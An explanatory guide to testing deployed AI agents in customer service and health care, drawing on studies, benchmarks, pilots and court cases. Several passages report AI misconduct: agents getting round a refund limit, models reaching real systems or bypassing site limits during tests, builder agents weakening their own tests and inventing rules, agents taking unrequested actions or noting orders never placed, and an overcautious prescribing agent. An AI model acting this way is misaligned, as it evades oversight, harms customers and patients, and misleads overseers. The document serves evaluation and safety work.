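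A guardrail test should continue after the first block. If a shop's refund tool rejects a $140 refund for exceeding the limit, the agent might explain the limit or ask an employee, but it might also split the refund into two payments or issue store credit. A tester who records only that the tool blocked the request would count all of these runs as successes. The shop should measure how often the agent tries to get the same result another way, and check whether its other tools enforce the same limit.

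This behaviour also makes testing risky. IMDA recommends realistic test environments but warns against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world. A shop can test its agent with a copy of its order database, invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. The test agent shouldn't hold credentials that work on the live system, since an instruction to stay inside the test is only a limit in the prompt.

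Testers also have to check that the environment is isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Before starting the agent, testers can try to connect from inside the environment to an outside address they control. They should repeat this check whenever the set-up changes.

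*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since added that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard isolated environment. It did find set-up errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

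*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This makes tests safer but less realistic, because a saved copy of a website won't reproduce every error, delay or change that an agent meets on the live site. The loss of realism is probably worth accepting for most deployers, at least until the agent has shown that it stops when a copy of the system blocks it.

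## What matters for agents in customer service?

How much weight to give each of these tests depends on the domain. In customer service, agents handle many cases, and most mistakes are small and reversible. Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, handles up to a million service chats a day during big promotions. At that volume, an agent that wrongly refused a refund in one chat in a thousand would fail 1,000 customers a day, but the company could correct most of these errors with an apology and a late payment.

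Customers are strangers to the agent, and some are dishonest. Someone who finds a message that gets a refund without a return can reuse it and share it. A few mistakes are also hard to undo. If an agent changes the email address on an account for an impostor, the impostor can lock the owner out and order goods with the stored card.

Four properties therefore rank high:

- **Policy adherence.** The company has usually written down what customers are owed. Two customers with the same problem should get the same answer, and the company may have to honour whatever its agent promises.
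- **Identity checks.** The agent can't see the customer, and every later step depends on knowing who it is.
- **Correct changes to records.** A wrong entry can send money to the wrong card or cancel an order the customer wanted.
- **Fair hand-over.** A customer with an unusual problem may have no other way to solve it if the agent can't help and doesn't pass the case on.

Agents most easily make mistakes in changing customer records when several requests interact. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. An agent can miss the second half of that instruction, cancel a whole order instead of one item, or make an early change that blocks a later one. Chen, Liu and Yu added a check before each change, but only in conversations with this kind of conflict. In a simulated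 shop, the check improved results on the conflicted requests in all three configurations they tried, but its effect across all requests was mixed. A shop could therefore use such a check only for complicated requests and keep simple returns fast.

### Containment and resolution

A tempting way to judge a service agent is by how many cases it keeps away from employees, because each one saves wages. This is containment, and it differs from three other quantities that matter more to the customer:

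- **Containment** = cases that involved no employee ÷ all cases the agent received
- **Resolution** = cases that ended with the problem solved ÷ all cases
- **Repeat contact** = cases after which the customer came back about the same problem within a set period ÷ all cases
- **Satisfaction** = the average rating from customers who gave one

Suppose the shop hides the button for reaching an employee. The table shows how 1,000 requests might end before and after the change.

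| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without an employee | 600, of which 540 solved | 800, of which 600 solved |
| Cases with an employee | 400, of which 380 solved | 200, of which 190 solved |
| Containment | 60% | 80% |
| Resolution | 92% | 79% |
| Customers left unhelped | 80 | 210 |

Containment rises by 20 percentage points, but the number of unhelped customers more than doubles. The repeat-contact rate would reflect part of that increase. If half of the unhelped customers come back, it rises from 4% to 10.5%. The other half give up, and in the shop's logs they look much like customers who got what they wanted.

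Resolution is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether the agent solved the problem. Ratings and repeat contacts can mislead, since a customer who gets a clear, correct refusal may still leave one star and write again the next day. The shop can have employees review a random sample of contained cases, including abandoned ones, and compare each outcome with the policy and the order records. Correct refusals should count as resolved, as they do for task success.

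### The Alibaba experiment

These measures also diverged in a real service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports an experiment from August 2024 in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 Taobao service workers to two groups. Everyone worked as usual for the first two weeks of the month. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the workers supervised an LLM agent and the other 345 continued without one. The data cover 680,676 chats.

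The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied Alibaba's standard procedures. The supervising worker could take over at any time. Monitoring software also handed a chat to the worker if the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers in the control group handled the same kinds of request themselves, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed after the agent was introduced.

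| Change due to the agent | Standardised ("AI-eligible") requests | Other requests | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |

(The paper gives 16.8% for the largest fall in duration because it reads a change in the logarithm as a percentage.)

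Repeat contact barely changed overall. For the standardised requests, though, the estimate has a margin of error of about three points, so the data are compatible with both no change and a five-point rise. When the researchers analysed results by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant 2.5-point rise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agent solved as many problems as the workers did.

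Ratings for the other requests rose even though the agent did not handle them. The supervising workers switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken over some of their work. A company would need to track ratings for the two groups of chats separately to see both this rise and the fall among the agent's customers, which the average for all chats would hide.

The researchers then took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and matched each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone.

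| How the agent's chat continued | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hand-over | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Software handed over a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
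| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The first row shows the contained chats. They took about half as long as chats with a worker and led to no more repeat contact, yet customers rated them almost a point lower. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style. Whatever the cause, raising containment in this service could have made customers less satisfied without leaving more problems unsolved.

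Hand-overs from the agent to a human worker for technical reasons worked well but took extra time. Hand-overs prompted by customer frustration came later in the chat and worked badly. Workers then took less initiative and sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical hand-over. When workers stepped in on their own judgment, they did so earlier, and ratings fell less.

This second comparison is less reliable than the first because the researchers matched chats on how they began rather than assigning them to the four groups at random. All the chats in the frustrated group later went wrong, but some of the matching human chats went well, so the comparison probably overstates the harm of a late hand-over. The same problem makes the low ratings in the first row more striking, since those chats had gone smoothly enough not to trigger a hand-over.

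The setting also limits the findings. Most of the contained chats were about payments, the trial of the agent lasted 17 days, and only 17% of chats received a rating. Taobao's gig workers were paid by the number of chats for standardised requests, apparently without the quality bonus they could earn on other requests, so they had little financial reason to rescue a difficult chat. The agent dates from 2024, and a current model would probably need fewer rescues. Effect sizes will differ at other companies, but those companies will probably still need to measure speed, repeat contact and satisfaction separately.

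### Dialpad's test of support procedures

A live experiment shows what happens to customers but not how closely an agent followed the company's procedures. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents follow procedures, using work done for Dialpad, a business communications company. A language model extracted the steps that human employees had taken in about 350,000 transcripts of real support conversations from ten industries, and software grouped these steps into 858 workflows. After a model and domain experts filtered the workflows, 80 written procedures remained.

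The researchers used these to generate 1,800 scenarios with invented customers and simulated versions of Dialpad's tools. GPT-5.5 played through the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the researchers kept the 500 best of those GPT-5.5 completed successfully.

The study ran 17 models on the 500 scenarios and graded every conversation in two ways. A rule-based checker tested whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and whether the conversation had ended. Five LLM judges also graded each conversation separately. To pass with a judge, the agent had to solve the problem or correctly hand it over or decline it, score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the procedure and for respecting the guardrails, hallucinate no actions, and pass the rule-based checks.

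| Model | Rule-based checks | Mean of five judges | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8–58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 25.0–50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6–31.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6–17.0% |

Ministral 8B, a small open model, scored better than Qwen3.5-9B on the rules but worse with every judge. The checker never compared the final records with the correct ones, so the gap is a reason to doubt these particular rules, not rule-based checks in general.

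GPT-5.4 scored 4.7 out of 5 for respecting guardrails but only 3.5 for following the procedure. It rarely did anything forbidden and more often skipped something required. A list of prohibited actions therefore covers only part of what a service agent must do to follow policy.

The judges agreed far more on which models were best than on how good they were. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, but if Dialpad had required a 50% pass rate, the model would have passed with two judges and failed with three. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 84% of conversations on average, but since most conversations failed, two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.524, which the researchers call moderate. They had no human verdicts to compare with, so it is unclear whether the strict judges or the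 lenient ones are right.

GPT-5.5 had completed all 500 scenarios, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the task was impossible, which has been a problem in other benchmarks. But selecting scenarios this way also removed whatever GPT-5.5 couldn't do, so a company's real workload may be harder than the test. On the other hand, the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and models that reason for longer might score higher.

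### The τ-bench family

Dialpad keeps its procedures confidential, so most public comparisons of service agents use τ-bench and its successors. The original version, released in June 2024, has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026), and almost half of its tools change records. Yao and colleagues reported at the time that even GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. Sierra, which created the benchmark and also builds service agents, has since released harder versions.

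| Version | What the agent has to do | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (June 2024) | Serve customers of a shop or an airline | Below 50% in 2024, above 80% for leading models in 2026 |
| τ²-bench telecom (June 2025) | Guide a customer who has to carry out some of the steps on their own phone | 99.1% in November 2026 |
| τ-Banking (March 2026, part of τ³-bench) | Find the rules in a bank's documents and act on them | 25.5% at release, 51.3% by December 2026 |
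| τ-voice (March 2026, part of τ³-bench) | Do the shop, airline and telecom tasks by telephone | 30% for a model from August 2025, 67% for one from April 2026 |
| τ^τ-bench (September 2026) | Build a service agent from a company's records | 23.9% |

The telecom figure comes from the *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two models share the top score and a third has 98.8%, so the test no longer helps a company choose between leading models.

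Banking is harder because the rules are spread over 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that an average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to discover them. When the benchmark came out, giving GPT-5.2 the exact documents it needed raised its score only from about 25% to 40%, so most failures had causes other than search. One common mistake was to do what the customer wanted but also something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

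GPT-5.5 later succeeded on 37.4% of single attempts and completed 20.6% of tasks four times in a row. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% four times in a row (0.374⁴). The model must therefore be fairly reliable on some tasks and almost always fail on others, so a bank could start with the kinds of request it handles well. The current record of 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, is from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. Part of the rise may come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

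Identity checks are the weak point on the telephone. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* (2026) describes calls in which the agent mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code, the check fails and nothing after it can succeed. The best voice model in Sierra's *𝜏-voice* trailed the best text models, which scored about 85% on the same 278 tasks. The accents in the test come from synthetic voices. A company with telephone customers should measure how often genuine customers fail the identity check, broken down by accent and line quality. It should also measure how often impostors pass, because loosening the check to help genuine customers would help impostors too.

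*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, tests whether coding agents can build a service agent from a company's handbooks, emails and call transcripts, with a simulated client available to answer questions. The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations. Agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%, although the expert knew the correct rules in advance. On tasks where only the client knew some of the requirements, builders that asked no questions averaged 16%, and those that asked at least four averaged 50%. Some builders also weakened their own tests when the agent failed them, and one invented a missing company rule and tested for it. A company that lets an AI system build its service agent should therefore write the acceptance tests itself and keep them hidden from the builder.

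All these scores have known weaknesses. Sierra has corrected many faulty tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some remain unsolvable or have more than one correct result. It also argues that the way the benchmark combines scores overstates how well some models perform. The results are most useful for ruling out models that struggle with invented customers and tidy policies, since real ones are unlikely to be easier.

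### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Database checks give little protection against a wrong statement about policy, and the best-known legal case about a service chatbot was about such a statement. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the application.

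Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct rule was available through the link. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

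The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than a current agent. The case is still a good argument for measuring grounding claim by claim. A test that only checked whether the answer cited the right page would have passed the chatbot's answer, which made a false claim beside a correct link.

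Singapore Airlines used a suitable method to test the search assistant on its public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the testing firm put 2,800 questions to the assistant, many with misspellings or synonyms. An LLM compared the claims in each answer with a correct answer and scored them for precision and completeness. Separate metrics measured whether the assistant retrieved the right documents and whether its claims matched them, which helps to locate a fault.

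Resaro suggests that later tests should weight claims by importance. Moffatt's experience supports this, since one wrong claim cost the customer about C$650. An airline could score statements about prices, deadlines and entitlements separately from the rest.

### Metrics, guardrails and hard gates for customer service

The evidence supports a fairly short list of metrics, with different ones before and after release.

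| Metric | How to measure it | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution | Compare final records with the right outcome before release, and review a sample of live cases afterwards | Containment can rise while it falls |
| Policy adherence | Share of cases in which the agent followed a rule, among cases where the rule applied | Models leave out required steps more often than they break prohibitions |
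| Grounding of promises | Share of statements about money, deadlines and rights that current policy supports | The company may have to honour them |
| Unrequested and hallucinated actions | Compare every action and every claimed action with the customer's request and the tool log | A correct main action can hide both |
| Hand-over errors | Missed and needless hand-overs, and the time from the first sign of trouble to a person | Late hand-overs to frustrated customers went worst at Alibaba |
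| Repeat contact and satisfaction | Separate figures for contained chats, handed-over chats and chats with employees only | An overall average can hide a fall in one group |

A company should measure pass^k alongside correct resolution. Containment is worth recording as a measure of cost, but a company shouldn't set a target for it alone, because the easiest way to meet that target is to make employees harder to reach.

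The guardrails should be built into the software around the tools. The account and payment tools should work only after an identity check and only on that customer's records. Refund limits should apply to each customer over a period as well as to each order, because a dishonest customer can repeat a trick that works. Before any change, the software can show the customer what will happen and wait for agreement. When a customer asks for a person, the software should give them a way to reach one without relying on the model's judgment. Under the cost rule, reviewing every small refund would cost more than it saves, so employees' time is better spent on large payments, changes to login details and conflicting requests.

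A reasonable set of hard gates would require zero test cases in which:

- money moves, or an account changes, for someone who hasn't passed the identity check or has no right to that account
- the agent reveals one customer's personal data to another
- a payment exceeds the ceiling without an employee's approval
- a customer clearly asks for a person and has no way to reach one

These failures are hard to reverse or easy to exploit. Fixed code can prevent most of them, so a single one in testing usually points to a fault that the company can repair before release. No code can completely rule out wrong statements about policy, but the typical loss is small. A strict target is enough for most of them if the company honours what its agent promised, because the customer then loses nothing and the company has a financial reason to improve the agent's grounding.

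## What matters for agents in health care and mental health?

Most cases in health care are routine, but the rare serious mistake may cause permanent harm, such as a stroke. Money can't reverse that harm the way it can repay a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot. Many of the worst mistakes are omissions, such as an allergy missing from a summary or a symptom the agent never asked about. Guardrails that block tool calls and grounding checks that catch false sentences don't detect these omissions. The people affected may be ill, frightened, very young or very old, and few can tell when advice is incomplete.

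Which mistakes matter most depends on who acts on the agent's output:

- **A note-writing assistant** drafts the record of a visit for a doctor to check and sign. The main danger is a missing or invented fact that the doctor overlooks.
- **A triage adviser** tells patients how urgently they need care. No professional reads the advice first, so the main danger is that someone with an emergency stays at home.
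- **A prescribing agent** sends orders to a pharmacy. It can renew a drug that has become dangerous, and it can also hold up one that the patient needs.

The medical chatbot in IMDA's example wrote summaries and gave triage advice, and a single score for such a system would mix two very different risks.

### Omissions in notes and summaries

Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* considers a case in which a summary prepared before surgery leaves out the drug. The anaesthetist might then give the usual high concentration of oxygen, which can scar such a patient's lungs, sometimes fatally.

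Scores that compare a summary's wording with a reference text don't measure missing information, and the paper concludes that people still have to check the summary against the source by hand. A hospital can reduce this work by having clinicians go through a set of test records once and mark the facts that could change treatment, then measuring how many of those facts the summaries include. A clinician can review each missing fact. After release, the hospital can count how often doctors add a missing fact before signing, though this will undercount omissions because doctors overlook some of them.

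### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means advising less care than a patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. For emergencies, two rates capture these errors:

- **Sensitivity** = emergencies that the adviser sends to emergency care ÷ all emergencies
- **Specificity** = other cases that the adviser doesn't send to emergency care ÷ all other cases

Suppose 1,000 people consult a triage adviser and 50 of them have an emergency.

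| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to emergency care | 40 | 95 |
| Advised to wait or book an appointment | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. Specificity is 855/950, or 90%, so the false alarm rate is 10%. The adviser gives the right advice to 895 of the 1,000 people, or 89.5%. A program that told everyone to stay at home would give the right advice to 95% of them but miss all 50 emergencies.

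An adviser can always raise its sensitivity by sending more people to hospital. The 95 people it sends needlessly lose time and money, and they lengthen the queue for the 40 who need hospital care. It makes sense for a deployer to set the highest under-triage rate it will accept, and then choose the version within that limit that has the least over-triage.

### Triage by consumer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians set the correct urgency of each case, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms,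 and collected 960 responses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in their study. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but did worse when the danger was less obvious. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. A grader that checked only whether the answer mentioned the warning signs would have passed this answer.

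*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the 52% as a guide to real use. It tested six leading models on the four cases behind that figure. Measured under-triage was 17% with the original answer format, 21% when the models read more natural messages and had to choose a letter, and 50% when they could answer those messages freely. Every "miss" in the free answers was a recommendation to get care the same day, and most were conditional plans that depended on the patient's next message. Evaluators therefore have good reason to let a model ask questions, and to give it scripted answers, before they score its advice. The chatbots' advice may still be unsafe, because care later the same day may be too late for a patient whose breathing is failing.

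*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on respiratory questions and reports high-risk cases separately. Each chatbot gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or acceptable urgency, all cases | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Over-triage, all cases | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
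| Under-triage, all cases | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

For all three, under-triage was about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk cases as overall. The samples are small (8% is four responses), but a deployer that saw only the overall rate would underestimate under-triage in the high-risk cases, where it matters most.

Human triage, the natural comparison, is far from perfect. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency as physicians for 53% of about 1,500 children. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, matched the physicians for 76%, and Grok 3 for 47%. An agent that disagrees with a physician in an ambiguous case isn't necessarily worse than the existing service. But the study treated the physicians' judgment as correct, so it measured agreement with them and not which children came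 to harm.

### HealthBench and PhysicianBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) moved medical testing of language models away from exam questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 applied them. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor, covers clinicians' own questions, including those about documentation and research. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the successor's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and that answers written by physicians scored 0.437 out of 1.

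An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available, so a detailed answer can score well despite a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 5 points for each of six other items. An answer that includes everything except the ambulance scores 30/40, or 75%. Length can also affect the score, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted version. A model that scores above 0.437 has covered more of the rubric than the physicians' written answers did, but that doesn't mean its patients would do better. *MDIA* makes a similar point and adds that OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it also sells models.

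*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can act in a patient's record, which neither version of HealthBench requires. Its 100 tasks are based on real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The agent searches a copy of a hospital record system, decides on treatment, places orders and writes a note, making an average of 27 tool calls per task. Code checks the orders in the record, and LLM judges assess much of the reasoning and writing. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint in it.

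GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. The scoring is strict, so most of its decisions may still have been right. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that independently passed 89% of them would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7). The kinds of failure are more useful than these dated rates. The two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action failed, it was usually because the agent had described the right order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor who read only the note would think the test or drug had been ordered.

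### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

The best evidence from live care concerns an assistant that advises clinicians and leaves the decision to them. *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that checked their notes and decisions during the visit and warned them of possible errors. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

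Patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no significant difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a large study may miss a real benefit. Still, fewer documented errors do not prove that patients are healthier. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research. The clinics had to encourage clinicians to use the tool, so a hospital that copies it should measure how often clinicians act on a serious warning. These results do not show how the same model would perform without a clinician.

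### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot is meant to remove the clinician's approval in stages. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals under a temporary waiver of state rules. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the chatbot to renewing 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

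Before it decides, the agent verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the label and looks up the latest prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent tests and whether the treatment is working. It must hand the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription, information conflicts, or the case is complex or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

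| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check. It also reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disagreements, at least one doctor supported 97% of the recommendations. When the agent passed a case on for clinical reasons, doctors agreed with that decision 69% of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious.

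These figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity and specificity. Take 1,000 requests, treat the doctors' final view as correct, and assume that the agent held back all the others for clinical reasons:

- Of 720 recommended renewals, doctors would support 698 and question 22.
- Of 280 cases held back, doctors would hold back 193 and renew 87.

The agent would then catch 193 of 215 questionable renewals (90%) and approve 698 of 785 suitable ones (89%). "Questionable" often meant that a doctor wanted more information. The state says Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate risk at most.

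The reviews warrant caution because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case on the information the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, it and both doctors could approve the same unsafe renewal. A check against the patient's full health record would catch some of these omissions. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to that record. The State of Utah's slide deck *Healthcare AI* lists better use of records among later improvements, along with the removal of one drug and the start of an outside evaluation.

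The sample of 250 patients is also small. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in it (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). The safety protocol lists benchmarks, such as agreement with doctors and the rate of hand-overs, but gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell what result would keep the agent in phase one.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses under deliberate attack. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked that the pilot be suspended. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That reason is reasonable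 for phase one but won't apply once renewals go out before a doctor reviews them.

Utah's slides describe the agent's overcaution as good. Overcaution is the safer error for most of the listed drugs, but the list includes blood thinners, and a patient who runs out of one while waiting for a doctor may have a stroke. The time between the agent's hand-over and the doctor's decision therefore needs its own target.

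### Medical device rules

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which Nolla Health's agent issues first prescriptions for acne creams. The agent can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether such a system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the question remains open in practice.

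An agent's role also affects whether it is regulated as a medical device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so a triage adviser is more likely to count as a device than a tool like AI Consult. In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body. A deployer should establish which rules apply before choosing metrics, because a regulator may require particular evidence.

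### Suicide risk and long conversations

Every kind of health agent will have users who are thinking about suicide. Utah's renewal list, for instance, includes common antidepressants. Testers should first measure how often an agent recognizes suicide risk, broken down by level of risk. ChatGPT Health was designed to show the number of a US crisis line in high-risk situations, but Mount Sinai reports that these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. An overall alert rate would hide that reversal, so testers should report sensitivity separately for passing thoughts, stated intent and a specific plan.

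Recognizing danger helps only if the user then reaches someone. A test of hand-over can check whether the reply addresses the danger directly, names a service that operates where the user lives, and avoids returning to the original task as if nothing had happened. A clinic with its own staff can also measure how long they take to respond. False alarms matter much less when the agent only shows a phone number, which takes the user a few seconds to read, than when it calls the police or ends the conversation. A person should normally decide whether to take either of those last two steps.

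Single messages are a poor test because risk can emerge gradually. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. In October, it reported that updated models met its standards more than 95% of the time in long conversations on its own test. To check this independently, testers can place the same disclosure at the 2nd, 20th and 100th message, or spread it over several messages, and compare the results. They should grade a conversation by its worst reply, because a small risk in each reply adds up over a long conversation, as it does over repeated attacks.

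Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Whether or not these allegations are true, an agent can recognise every explicit threat of suicide and still reinforce a user's delusions over hundreds of messages. Testers therefore need long conversations about false beliefs as well as tests of crisis recognition.

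Some states now regulate these systems. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, California operators must also report how many referrals they made each year. That number excludes people the chatbot missed, so meeting the legal requirement doesn't replace measuring sensitivity. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or providing therapy, although licensed professionals may use it for administrative support.

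### Metrics, guardrails and hard gates for health care

The right set depends on the agent's role, and an agent with two roles needs both rows.

| Role | Main metrics | Guardrails | Hard gate: no test case in which... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writing | Completeness on critical facts; invented facts; corrections by doctors | A doctor signs every note; the software lists allergies and current drugs straight from the record | the note records an order that nobody placed |
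| Triage | Under-triage in high-risk cases; over-triage; results by patient group | Fixed questions about warning signs; a route to a nurse or doctor | a textbook emergency gets advice to wait |
| Prescribing | Questionable renewals approved; suitable ones held up; time to a doctor's decision | A drug list and dose limits in code; identity check; database lookup; staged review | a drug goes to the wrong patient, or falls outside the permitted list or dose |
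| Mental health support | Sensitivity by level of risk; completed hand-overs; worst reply in long conversations | A separate check on every message; crisis contacts that don't depend on the agent | a user states a plan for suicide and gets no crisis help, or gets help with the method |

The hard gates cover cases in which competent clinicians would agree on the answer. Doctors disagree about ambiguous cases, so these need a target instead, and a sensible one is for the agent to do at least as well as the clinicians who handle them now. Under the cost rule, when a mistake could kill a patient, the agent must be close to 100% confident before it acts alone. Staged review like Utah's is therefore a better way to start than trusting the agent's confidence, provided that the deployer publishes in advance what would stop the next stage.

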